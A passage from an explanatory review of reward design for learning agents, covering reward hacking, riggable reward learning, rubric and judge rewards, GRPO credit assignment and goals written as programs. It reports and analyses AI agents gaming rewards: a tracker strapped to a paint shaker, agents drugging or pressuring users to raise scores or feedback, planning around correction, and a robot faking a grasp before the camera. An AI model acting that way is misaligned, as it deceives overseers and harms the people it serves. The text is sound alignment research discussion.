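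Swimming is the only change that makes her healthier, but it raises the reward the least. An assistant that tried all four changes and compared the rewards would recommend swimming last.

If the designer counts no more than 10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep, the pills score only 10.3, less than her old routine, but the inflamed knee and the paint shaker both score 12.8, still more than swimming. Changing the weights cannot fully solve the problem either. The day with the shaker matches her old routine on sleep and heart rate and has more steps, so no set of positive weights will rank it lower. The designer needs another signal, such as her location or a daily question about pain, and the agent may find a way to distort that too.

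### Byrnes's objection and the reply from feedback

Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, is mainly worried about agents far more capable than a fitness app. Such an agent could raise a user's step count by threatening to kill her if she didn't exercise, and her sleep score by drugging her. If her goal was to learn Spanish within five years, it could make copies of itself to earn or steal money, which it might use to hire tutors or bribe whoever runs the exam.

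Byrnes pictures the two-level system as a device that sets coefficients on, say, 100 signals, guided by a user with one button for "good" and another for "bad". The device's flexibility doesn't help if every reward function it can choose would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible. He calls this space of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". The paint shaker is a harmless instance of the same problem, since no choice of positive weights gets rid of it.

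Byrnes's argument depends on the word "every", which he supports with examples and an offer to explain how to game any reward function someone writes down, but not with a proof. The network in Silver and Sutton's sketch also reads the conversation, so it could take account of "my knee hurts" as well as weight 100 signals. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects reward hacking to return as a serious problem because programmers write reward functions in code and not in natural language. A network that reads the user's words weakens this point somewhat. He grants that the code can contain a second learning system, but thinks this changes only how the reward is gamed.

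Silver and Sutton had already replied to this kind of objection by arguing that feedback can correct a bad reward over time. They use the well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up the Earth's resources. If people showed concern, they argue, the reward could change long before that point. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone gaming the system, and they add that neither process guarantees perfect alignment.

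The reply works well for the paint shaker. The user sees it and gives the assistant 1 out of 10, and the upper level stops rewarding steps. It works less well for the sleeping pills, because she may feel rested and give them an 8 for months before noticing that she is weaker. Feedback corrects harm that the user can see and dislikes, which is also the harm an expert would most likely have caught in advance.

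Byrnes accepts that, for now, engineers can switch off an agent if they dislike what it does, change the reward and train it again. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Silver and Sutton also mention in a footnote that the user's feedback could be the agent's only real reward, with the heart rate and step counts used as aids to earning it. Byrnes answers that the agent could then do best by pressuring or altering the user so that she gives more favorable feedback.

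He considers limiting the agent to short-term goals, such as her fitness over the next hour. Such an agent would have less reason to scheme, but it also couldn't plan for the long term, and long-term planning was much of the appeal of learning from consequences.

### Learning a reward while pursuing it

Threats and bribery require a very capable agent, but even a simple one can interfere with its own correction. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn what their reward is while trying to maximise it, as the assistant with the Sunday rating would have to.

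In their example, a child is choosing whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, whose answer determines which career will be rewarded. Banking is easier and would bring 10 points, while medicine would bring 1. Whether the child can manipulate the outcome depends on how the parents would answer.

| What the child knows beforehand | What choosing a parent changes | Name for the process |
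|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child does not know on what | Nothing, since both would give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Sometimes the answer, but the chance of "banker" is always one half | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The answer itself | Riggable |

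A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. It is unriggable if the agent expects to learn the same reward function, on average, whichever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An example of a riggable process is a child asking one parent which career to pursue, knowing that each parent would name a different one. The child learns nothing from the answer, because picking the parent amounts to picking the career.

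A riggable agent will even accept a penalty to get the easier reward. Armstrong and colleagues subtract 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point for medicine. Yet a future banker and a future doctor would each have been better off without the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a sacrifice. Any riggable process leads to this sacrifice under some relabelling of its rewards.

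An agent can still manipulate an unriggable reward process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will always make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

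Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents by trial and error on a grid of twelve squares, with money in one direction, a stethoscope in another and a parent on either side. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. While it stayed uncertain, it valued the money at half of 10, so walking straight to the money brought an apparent reward of 4.9. Under the reward either parent would have named, the same walk was worth −0.1, while going to the stethoscope was worth 0.9.

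The fitness assistant could fall into the same habit without any plan to deceive. Suppose that when it requests a rating after a sunny stroll, its user asks for more walking, and when it requests one while she is climbing the stairs, she asks for help with her knee. Rewards for walking are easier to earn than rewards for rehabilitation, so if training uses the rewards that the adjusted network later produces, it will reinforce asking after strolls.

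Silver and Sutton leave this detail of the design open. The assistant could instead judge its future only by today's reward function. It would then gain nothing from steering her towards an easier goal, but it would have a reason to avoid her feedback altogether, since any change to the reward function would make it do worse by today's version.

These experiments are tiny, and the agents could track exactly which reward each answer implied. They show that the incentive exists and that ordinary trial and error can find it, but not how often a real assistant would find it. They are still evidence that feedback doesn't fully answer Byrnes, because when a user can correct the reward, the agent can influence those corrections.

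Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy based on an imaginary envelope. If an agent must maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't affect that reward. If the reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. Their remedy is to tell the agent to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. It can still write a message, but the message gives no information about what would otherwise have been there.

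This remedy works badly for open-ended goals. After a year with a good tutor, the learner of Spanish wants to follow jokes, partly because of the tutor. Without it, she might still want only to order lunch. A tutor built on the envelope rule would have to serve the goals she would have had without lessons. The rule protects her from manipulation by ignoring every change in her standards that the tutor helped cause, including changes she is glad of.

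Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make a process unriggable, its designers must settle a great deal rigorously in advance, and nobody can do that for a goal whose standards develop along the way. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to change.

### Rewards the agent cannot see

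The paint shaker became a problem because the step count was the reward. A designer could instead treat the step count as evidence about a reward that the agent never perceives directly. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy) analyses agents that can find out how well they are doing only by running an experiment, which may use up resources. People often pursue goals without perceiving the results. For example, someone in Dominica who donates money to prevent malaria in Africa usually never sees the life it saves.

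Some rewards of this kind are impossible to learn. Suppose one of two actions is always right, but the agent observes the same thing whichever it takes. Then no amount of experience will show it which action to prefer. Giving the agent its own best guess of the reward would hide this problem. If each action is equally likely to be right, the agent would get ½ for either one, whereas an agent that knew the right action would get 1 every time.

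Kosoy therefore requires the reward to depend only on differences that some sequence of actions could reveal. Two states of the world that no experiment can tell apart must have the same reward. A gamble between two states must also be worth the average of the two, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, and the reward must not jump when the state changes only slightly. Kosoy proves that for any such reward r there is an experiment, certain to end, and a way f of scoring its results, such that

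r(s) = the average of f(results) when the experiment starts in state s

A single experiment may give a misleading score, but the errors cancel out on average.

Measuring an outcome can interfere with achieving it. Kosoy imagines a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, using levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but doing so sets off machinery that ruins the metal. The machine has to look sometimes to learn, then keep the shutter closed to end up with any paperclips. A language tutor faces a milder version of the same problem, since every week of testing is a week without lessons.

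For the fitness assistant, the experiment might be a treadmill test at a clinic. Steps and heart rate would then help it guess the result between visits. Putting the tracker on a paint shaker would earn no reward and would deprive the assistant of useful information. But if the designer chose "read the tracker" as the experiment, the shaker would count as a real improvement. Kosoy's framework describes how an agent can pursue a result it can rarely check, but someone still has to choose the check and decide how to score it.

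Kosoy also proves a limit on regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets than one that knew its environment from the start. The proof covers agents that can fully observe their situation but don't know how much reward it brings, like a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It also assumes that every mistake can be undone. This holds for the robot, which can safely weigh one ball of each kind. It fails for a health assistant that tries to find out whether someone needs her heart medicine by having her stop taking it. Kosoy suggests that an adviser who knows the dangers could steer the agent away from them.

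### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver now has a company where he can try learning from experience on a large scale. He became a director of London-based Ineffable Intelligence in January 2026, after leaving Google DeepMind. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, according to the *Fortune* article *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the six new ‘cofounders’ had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, has also used AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms.

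Ineffable aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, without first training on human data. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn from the consequences of its own actions "in a world built to teach it", with the Era of Experience as a guide. Neither they nor Kahn identifies the reward. Ineffable confirmed the hires to Kahn but declined to say more.

One way to build a world for teaching is to simulate it, so that its builders can decide exactly what earns a reward, as they can in StarCraft. Sutton has taken a different direction with Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed. According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows from real experience. A simulation can still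 provide millions of attempts at a goal that takes a person years. Its builders could include simulated users who rate the agent every Sunday, but they would first have to program what satisfies those users.

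## The view that a judge should score the result

Whoever builds a simulated user has to program what satisfies it. Real people can often judge a result without being able to state the rule they used. A Spanish teacher who compares two complaint letters written to the electricity company can tell which one is more likely to get an answer. If she had to define a good letter, she would probably say that it is clear and has the right tone, but the worse letter might well fit that definition too.

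Some researchers therefore leave out the definition and have a judge grade what the agent produced, using the grade as the reward. Silver and Sutton would still count most of these grades as prejudgement, because the judge grades the output before it has had any effect, such as when the judge reads the letter before the electricity company does.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The first judges were people, who tend to find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give consistent marks out of ten. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such choices into a reward. They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict which clip a person would prefer. If r(A) is the total reward the network gives to clip A, the predicted chance that someone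 prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with r as its reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which are hard to define in code, from about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

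Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, considered results that are too long or complicated for a person to judge unaided. They assumed that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. For a fantasy novel, for example, other agents could help the human judge grade the book by summarising the plot and checking the prose.

Chatbot developers later adopted learning from comparisons on a large scale, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its main drawback is that nobody can read the standard it applies. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the criteria usually stay implicit in people's choices or in the network's parameters. The reward model might give a letter a score of 2.3 with no explanation.

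### Why checkable answers pulled ahead

In mathematics and programming, developers found a simpler reward. The model gets 1 if its answer matches the known one or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. A program can easily check millions of attempts this way, and an elegant style doesn't affect the reward.

A language tutor could use the same method for verb endings, but not for a letter of condolence. Such a letter has no answer key, and two good ones may not share a sentence. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three obstacles to training on such work: the request leaves most criteria unstated, quality has several dimensions that are hard to combine, and an overall grade doesn't show which part of the work was at fault.

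*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. In the same month METR, which tests AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It found that public models succeed half the time on verifiable tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that they are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Both findings can be true, because performance on open-ended tasks can improve while performance on verifiable tasks improves faster. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because tasks that are hard to score in training are also hard to score in tests.

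### From a list of criteria to a training signal

A rubric replaces the single unexplained grade with a list of criteria that a judge can check separately. Suppose the request is "Write an email in Spanish to the electricity company, in under 120 words, disputing this bill."

In the system that Weng and colleagues built, GPT-5 first writes the criteria for each request and gives each one a weight. It sees only the request, before any answer exists, so the same criteria apply to every answer. Another model picks out the demands that a program can check exactly, such as the word limit, and writes code to check them. Nobody has to supply a reference answer or compare answers by hand.

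A third language model then reads an answer and marks each criterion "yes", "part" or "no", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. For one attempt at the email, the result might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes the right charge | 3 | Yes | 1 |
| Asks for a specific remedy | 2 | Part | 0.5 |
| Uses the formal *usted* throughout | 1 | No | 0 |

The rubric score is the weighted average, (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or about 0.67. The same model also gives the email an overall mark out of ten, without looking at the rubric, and the code reports what share of its checks the email passed. The reward combines all three:

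R = (s_rubric + s_code + α × s_overall) / (2 + α)

With an overall mark of 7 out of 10, a perfect code score and α = 1, the reward is (0.67 + 1 + 0.7) / 3, or 0.79. If a request contains nothing a program can check, the code score is left out and the denominator becomes 1 + α. Weng and colleagues gradually reduce α during training because they expect an overall impression to help most at the start and detailed criteria to matter more once the answers are decent.

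By itself, 0.79 doesn't show whether the model did well, because some requests are easier than others. An actor-critic system would use a value function to allow for this. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without one. The model answers the same request several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with its group:

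Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i. If it is positive, training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. A limit keeps any one update from changing the model too much. In Jin and colleagues' version, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability once the token is 28% more likely than when the model wrote the answer, and stops lowering it once the token is 20% less likely.

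If all the answers to a request get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that request. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so training doesn't penalize a bad sentence any more than the good ones around it. Zhang describes this crude equal credit for agents on long tasks.

### Directing blame to the faulty code

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Ant Group's Inclusion AI, try to solve both problems for small interactive web pages. A user might ask for a flashcard page that drills Spanish verbs and keeps score. People set the general rules for the rubrics, such as which failures are most serious, and a language model applies them to each request. The criteria cover what the page should show when it loads and what should happen when someone clicks or types.

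The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code, and the reward depends on how far the page gets through a series of gates:

- 0 if the output contains no usable page or the code has serious errors
- 0.1 if the code is valid but would not run properly
- 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P) if the page would run, where P is the sum of the penalties for its faults

The penalty is 0.35 for a missing core feature, 0.25 for a core feature that doesn't work and 0.02 for a slight display flaw. The total penalty, P, is capped just below 1, so any page that runs gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. Three missing core features reach this cap, and further faults then don't lower the reward.

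The system writes eight pages for each request, but four are enough to show how the rewards become advantages.

| Attempt at the flashcard page | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A syntax error stops it from loading | 0 | −1.10 |
| The code is valid but would not run | 0.1 | −0.87 |
| It works, except that the score never goes up | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| It meets every criterion | 1 | 1.21 |

The third page has a positive advantage because two of the others were much worse. Ordinary GRPO would therefore reinforce all of the page's code, including the lines that fail to update the score. To avoid this, the judge also quotes the code it identifies as the cause of each fault. A program finds those lines in the page, along with related code such as the function that contains them, and gives each token a weight that multiplies its advantage.

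| | Faulty code | Related code | All other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page with a negative advantage | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Page with a positive advantage | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

On the first page, the faulty lines are penalised three times as much as the rest. On the third page, the lines that fail to update the score are still reinforced, but less than the code that works. Jin and colleagues also tried penalising faulty code on every page, which gave worse results. They suggest that this penalty overrides the information that a page as a whole was better than the others.

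They first trained Ling-3.0-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, to imitate example pages. The table shows its average pass rate on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of interactive pages, after each kind of training.

| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None for this task | 9.05% |
| Imitation of examples | 26.85% |
| Imitation, then a reward of 1 only if the page meets every criterion | 27.00% |
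| Imitation, then the gated reward | 33.00% |
| Imitation, then the gated reward with faulty code penalised on every page | 37.00% |
| Imitation, then the gated reward with the token weights above | 41.25% |

The all-or-nothing reward added almost nothing, probably because all eight pages often failed, leaving no difference to learn from. Partial credit added 6 points, and directing the blame added another 8.25. In total, reinforcement learning raised the pass rate by 14.40 points over imitation alone, putting the model level with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 41.14%. On a second benchmark, ArtifactsBench, the model scored 76.19, which was 4.48 points higher than with imitation alone and above GPT-5's 72.55.

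Both benchmarks use their own scoring procedures, so the gains reflect more than the training judge's approval. The pass rate rose in five of MiniAppBench's six domains but fell from 31.58% to 24.14% in the sixth, software tools. Web pages are also relatively easy to judge for open-ended work, because a page either loads or doesn't, and a fault can usually be located in the code. A letter of condolence is harder to judge because it has no syntax check and can be cold overall without any one sentence being at fault.

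### Overall marks, reference answers and tested checks

The emails and letters are closer to what Weng and colleagues studied. They used RewardBench v2, a benchmark that tests whether a scorer ranks good answers above bad ones, and kept the same language model as judge throughout. The rubric alone scored 77.0 and the overall mark alone scored 80.0. Together they scored 84.7, and adding the code checks raised the score to 85.1. The rubric's careful list of criteria did worse than the unexplained overall mark, which supports the idea that quality is easier to recognise than to define, even for a model.

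When Weng and colleagues used the same scores as rewards to train a small model, the rubric improved its writing more than the overall mark did. The model started at 50.4 on WritingBench and reached 53.2 with the overall mark, 57.9 with the rubric and 59.3 with all three scores. The rubric may have worked better because similar answers often get the same mark out of ten, while a rubric separates them, and training needs those differences.

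Training with a ready-made reward model based on preferences came close on writing, at 58.7, but lowered the model's score for following explicit instructions from 57.1 to 56.1. The full combination raised that score to 69.2. Across four models, training with the combination raised the average score on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points.

Language models have known biases as judges. They tend to favour writing that resembles their own, and their choice between two texts can depend on which one comes first. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the judge out of training. It needs a reference answer for each request, meaning a good answer that already exists. After the model has reasoned and written its own answer, a program measures how probable the reference answer has become, using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model.

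The model makes 16 attempts at each request. If an attempt makes the reference more probable than 12 of the other 15 do, it earns 12/15, or 0.8. A second part of the reward covers the model's reasoning. It counts the steps that contain words such as "wait" or "but" and after which the reference becomes more probable. Each further step adds less to the reward, so that the model doesn't gain by adding such steps endlessly.

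With this method, the average over five writing scores and one mathematics score rose from 52.58 to 57.19 for Qwen3-8B and from 20.91 to 47.01 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of both gains came from imitating 20,000 examples of reasoning, which raised the averages to 55.17 and 44.30 before reinforcement learning. The perplexity reward beat a rubric reward on each of four writing tests, including WritingBench, where the scores were 78.19 and 76.40.

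Jiang and colleagues call their reward objective, but someone chose the reference answers. A story that is better than the reference but very different from it may well earn less reward than a dull imitation, which is the limit Silver and Sutton warned about. The evidence against using judges also depends partly on judges, because other language models graded the writing tests.

Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, keep the judges but test them first. In their example, a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. A model that only reads the report can still score it highly. Their system therefore ties each criterion to a procedure, such as recalculating the rate from the source rows, and requires evidence with each verdict, as in "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail".

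Before relying on a check, the system tests it on cases that should pass, cases with a planted error, and near misses. The system accepts a repair to a check only if the repair fixes a failure and breaks no case the check already got right. It then freezes the checks. The agent uses them to revise its work, and a panel of language models chooses among the resulting versions.

Feng and colleagues tried this on two benchmarks, one of office tasks and one of more general agent tasks. The frozen checks did not reverse the benchmark grader's order for 82.3% of pairs of results on the office tasks and 80.5% on the general tasks. The share of tasks the agent completed in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on the office tasks and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the general tasks. Average quality rose less, by 1.16 points out of 100 on the office tasks, which could be chance, and by 2.03 points on the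 general tasks.

They have not yet used the checks as a reward for reinforcement learning. That would be a harder test, because an agent has far more opportunity to find a flaw in a check over thousands of training updates than over a few revisions of a report. Language models also supply the answers treated as correct in the test cases, and the rule about repairs preserves those answers even when they are wrong.

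### Reward code still needs a success condition

In robotics, a language model can write the reward function as a short program. Eureka, the system that made this approach popular, writes several reward programs, trains a robot with each in simulation, keeps the best program and uses the training statistics to improve it. Choosing the best program still requires someone to define success.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) give an example of what the statistics miss. They told a simulated humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package to the target. Their system, RDA, adds a model that watches videos of the robot and describes what went wrong. When the robot leaned on the package with its torso, RDA rewrote the reward so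 that forward motion counted only while both hands were on the package.

GPT-4.1 scored videos of four humanoid tasks for how well the robot followed the instructions. RDA scored 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although RDA completed the tasks slightly less often. On the package task, RDA's robot was already delivering the package reliably when its instruction-following score was only 0.30, and later revisions raised that score to 0.68. This is good evidence for having a judge, because the success test measured only where the package ended up.

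But RDA is given a test for success and writes rewards that lead a robot to pass it. Its prompts give the model the environment's code, including the "success condition". In a task where a robot arm plugs in a charger, the plug must be within 5 millimetres of its goal and within 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, of the right angle.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) depends even more on a given measure of success. The system keeps a collection of small reward programs and takes a weighted sum of the best ones. It sets the weights by combining a language model's assessment with how closely each program's reward tracked the robot's performance during training. If all the new versions perform clearly worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the earlier collection.

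Across 17 simulated tasks, MLREF beat the best earlier method by 25.2% on average in one group, mainly locomotion, and by 6.6% in manipulation, where it had the highest score on only 2 of 10 tasks. But MLREF needs a performance score to set the weights and to decide whether to go back, and the benchmark supplies that score. Someone who wants to live in Spain has no such score. The program could write one reward for vocabulary and another for phone calls, but it would have no way to measure which one was helping. Both systems make a goal easier to learn, but someone else has to define it.

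### What a judge can miss

A judge rewards what looks good, so an agent may learn to appear successful without doing the task. OpenAI described an early case in *Learning from human preferences*, a 2017 post about the work with video clips. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the scene that helped people judge depth.

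The usual remedy is still to give the judge better evidence. Lee and colleagues give it a video, and Feng and colleagues give it a recalculated figure. Jin and colleagues' judge would benefit from more evidence, since it reads a page's code but never opens the page or clicks on anything. However, this remedy works only for flaws somebody has thought to look for. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still exploit a frozen reward, and a model may learn to seek the grader's approval for its own sake.

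Rubrics also leave out requirements that their writers didn't think of. In Feng and colleagues' system, three language models draft the requirements for a task, and if all three omit one, their own review can't detect the gap. Later tests on trial cases can catch it, but only if one of the cases happens to expose it. Similarly, a rubric for good Spanish written by a beginner might cover ordering lunch and paying rent but leave out jokes.

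One answer to this is an overall mark, which lets a judge penalise a fault that is on no list. The RewardBench results show that the mark catches things the rubric misses, but it also brings back the unexplained grade that rubrics were meant to replace. The other answer is to revise the list after seeing what goes wrong, as RDA did after the robot leaned on the package.

Revision also makes it easy to lower the standard on a bad day. Feng and colleagues allow changes only between rounds of work, so that an apparent improvement can't come from a changed standard. A learner could do the same by fixing her criteria for a term and revising them in the holidays. She could still lower them in the holidays, and the system could still lower its standard between rounds. The rule against losing earlier correct verdicts covers repairs made before the checks are frozen, and need not apply to revisions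 between rounds.

The method is also hard to extend from a single piece of work to a whole life. GRPO trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same request. A woman who moves to Valencia makes only one attempt, so there are no others from the same starting point to compare it with.

A defender could break the years into parts and have a judge grade each phone call or month. But a month of clumsy conversations may look worse than a month of neat grammar exercises and still do more for her Spanish. To grade the month fairly, the judge would have to predict its effects or wait until they were measured. The helpers that Leike and colleagues imagined could summarise ten years of diaries for the judge, but they couldn't report what would have happened if she had spent those years differently.

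The woman herself seems the natural judge because she knows most about those ten years, but by then living in Valencia will have changed what she thinks a good life is. If she had stayed at home, she might have been just as satisfied, by a different standard.

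## The view that goals are richer than rewards

The woman in Valencia would probably say she had been pursuing the same goal all along, even though her standards have changed. If she is right, the goal can't be any one of the rewards that she, a judge or a fitness tracker might have used. Some researchers think of a goal as a structured description that can produce rewards, much as a recipe can produce a shopping list.

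In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) argue that the reward hypothesis is simple but seems inadequate, both for people who want to give a machine a goal and for agents that set their own. Their talk *Goals in RL* lists four features a goal representation should have. Abstraction lets "avoid collisions" cover walls, dogs and other cars without a rule for each. Temporal extension lets a goal include an order of events, such as picking up a suitcase, then putting it down. Compositionality lets someone build new goals from parts of old ones. Grounding connects the goal to what an agent can observe.

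A reward function is usually well grounded, because it takes observations and returns a number, but the other features are harder to get. Davidson and Gureckis point out that reward functions compose mathematically but not semantically. Suppose a robot gets 1 point per second for standing on a rug and 1 point for each ball that lands in a bin. Adding the two doesn't produce the goal "throw balls into the bin from the rug", since the robot can collect points by standing on the rug without throwing anything. A short English phrase can express the combined goal, but it doesn't define what counts as throwing in terms a robot can use. Davidson and Gureckis suggest writing goals as programs, which combine almost as easily as phrases and which a computer can check.

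### Games written as programs

In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied the goals people invent. Online participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, and each made up a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers translated the final set of 98 games by hand into a small programming language. Every program describes the play and the scoring, and some also describe how to prepare the room or when the game ends.

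A simplified version of a game of throwing balls into a bin looks like this:

```
For some ball and some bin:
    at some moment      the player is holding the ball
    then, for a while   the ball is moving and nobody holds it
    then                the ball lies still inside the bin
Score: 1 point each time all this happens in order
```

Another program scores a game by going through the record of play and tracking which line the player has reached. When the ball leaves the player's hand, the program moves to the second line. If the ball comes to rest beside the bin, the player doesn't score a point.

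This tracking also solves the problem of the walker who must turn the same way at two junctions, because the program specifies what to remember, which is how far the player has got through the sequence.

Writing a goal as a program doesn't guarantee that the designer has described the right thing. A player can stand over the bin and drop the ball in, which earns a point because the ball moves without anyone holding it and comes to rest inside. Most people wouldn't call that a throw. But the loophole is easy to find by reading the program, and easy to close by adding a line about where the player must stand. One participant's game had such a rule, requiring the player to throw from beside the door.

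The participants reused parts heavily. Five grammatical structures accounted for almost half of all occurrences, while half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. Davidson and colleagues used this to build a system that invents new games from the same parts. It scores each game g by how much it resembles a human one:

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

φ(g) is a list of 89 features, such as the size of the program and whether people had ever managed what it asks for, and θ is a list of weights. To learn the weights, the researchers made 1,024 corrupted copies of each human game by replacing a random part of the program. Training then adjusted θ so that the real game scored higher than its copies. The formula has the same shape as the one for predicting which of two video clips a person prefers, with many corrupted games in place of the second clip.

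Searching only for the highest score would produce many versions of the same game. The system therefore keeps an archive of 2,000 slots, each for a different mixture of throwing, stacking and other activities. It picks a game from the archive, changes part of it at random, and keeps the result if its slot is empty or holds a game with a lower score. The search started from random programs, not human games. Half of the final 2,000 games scored higher than the median human game.

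A hundred other people then rated a sample of games without knowing where they came from. Some of the machine's games filled the same slots as human games, and others filled slots with no human games. In a statistical model of the ratings, human games scored 0.20 higher on human-likeness and 0.14 higher on fun to play than the machine's games from shared slots, differences that could easily be chance. They scored 1.40 and 1.02 higher than the machine's games from new slots. The machine was therefore good at producing variations on familiar kinds of game, but its new kinds were less convincing. One of the machine's games asked the player to throw golf balls into a bin but deducted four points for each ball that landed in it.

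Games with higher fitness scores got higher ratings for fun and clarity but lower ratings for creativity, so an agent that chose goals by fitness alone would tend to choose ordinary ones.

### Choosing what to pursue

An agent with an archive of 2,000 goals still needs a way to choose which to try. Researchers call an agent autotelic if it sets its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. Children do this readily. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes an experiment in which Chu and Schulz attached pencils to a wall, some within easy reach of four- and five-year-olds and others reachable only by jumping. Most children who were told to get a pencil took an easy one, but those invited to make a game of it preferred to jump. A reward of 1 for having a pencil would explain the first group's behaviour but not why the second group preferred to jump.

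Learning progress is one criterion for choosing among goals. The agent tracks how well it does at each goal and picks those at which it is improving fastest. A language learner who always orders lunch without mistakes makes no progress by ordering it again, or by listening to a comedian she can't follow at all. If her phone calls have gone from hopeless to passable in a month, she should make more calls.

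This criterion fails when improvement isn't visible. Someone trying every combination on a bicycle lock fails until they find the right one, but each failure leaves fewer combinations to try. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, call this hidden improvement latent learning progress and tested whether it guides people's choices.

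Their 175 participants, all university students, played alchemists who could learn to make six potions. On each of 144 turns, a player chose a potion, chose its ingredients in order and saw whether the flask filled. There was no payment for success. For each potion, the researchers calculated

L = 1 − (sequences tried) / (possible sequences)

A potion with two ingredients had 12 possible sequences, so L fell to 0.75 after three different sequences had failed and to 0.08 after eleven. It became 0 once the player found the recipe. Ordinary learning progress would have stayed at about 0 through the failures.

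The researchers then compared models that predicted which potion each player would choose next. A model using past success and latent progress fitted best for an estimated 63% of players, compared with 12% for one using past success and ordinary learning progress. Players tended to choose potions they had not yet mastered but were close to working out. They also chose four-ingredient potions more often than two-ingredient ones, even though they succeeded at them less often.

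Eight players kept returning to a few potions they already knew how to make. They succeeded on 67% of turns when they could choose the potion, but on only 46% in a final test that included every potion. Molinaro and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into such a small group. Still, the result shows why an agent's success rate on goals it chooses itself is a poor measure of what it has learned.

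Latent progress is also easier to calculate for potions than for most of life. A player could know that there were 12 possible sequences and cross one out after each failure. A learner whose phone call goes badly has no list of all possible calls, and can't cross out the sentence that failed, because it may work with somebody else next week.

Gershman proposes a criterion that needs no such list. He calls it a subjective function because it depends on what the agent currently expects, so that two agents with the same abilities may prefer different goals. For a goal g, let the reward R be 1 when the agent reaches g and 0 otherwise. V is the return the agent would actually get by pursuing g, and V̂ is its own estimate of that return. At each step t, the prediction error, familiar from temporal-difference learning, is

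δₜ = Rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − V̂ₜ

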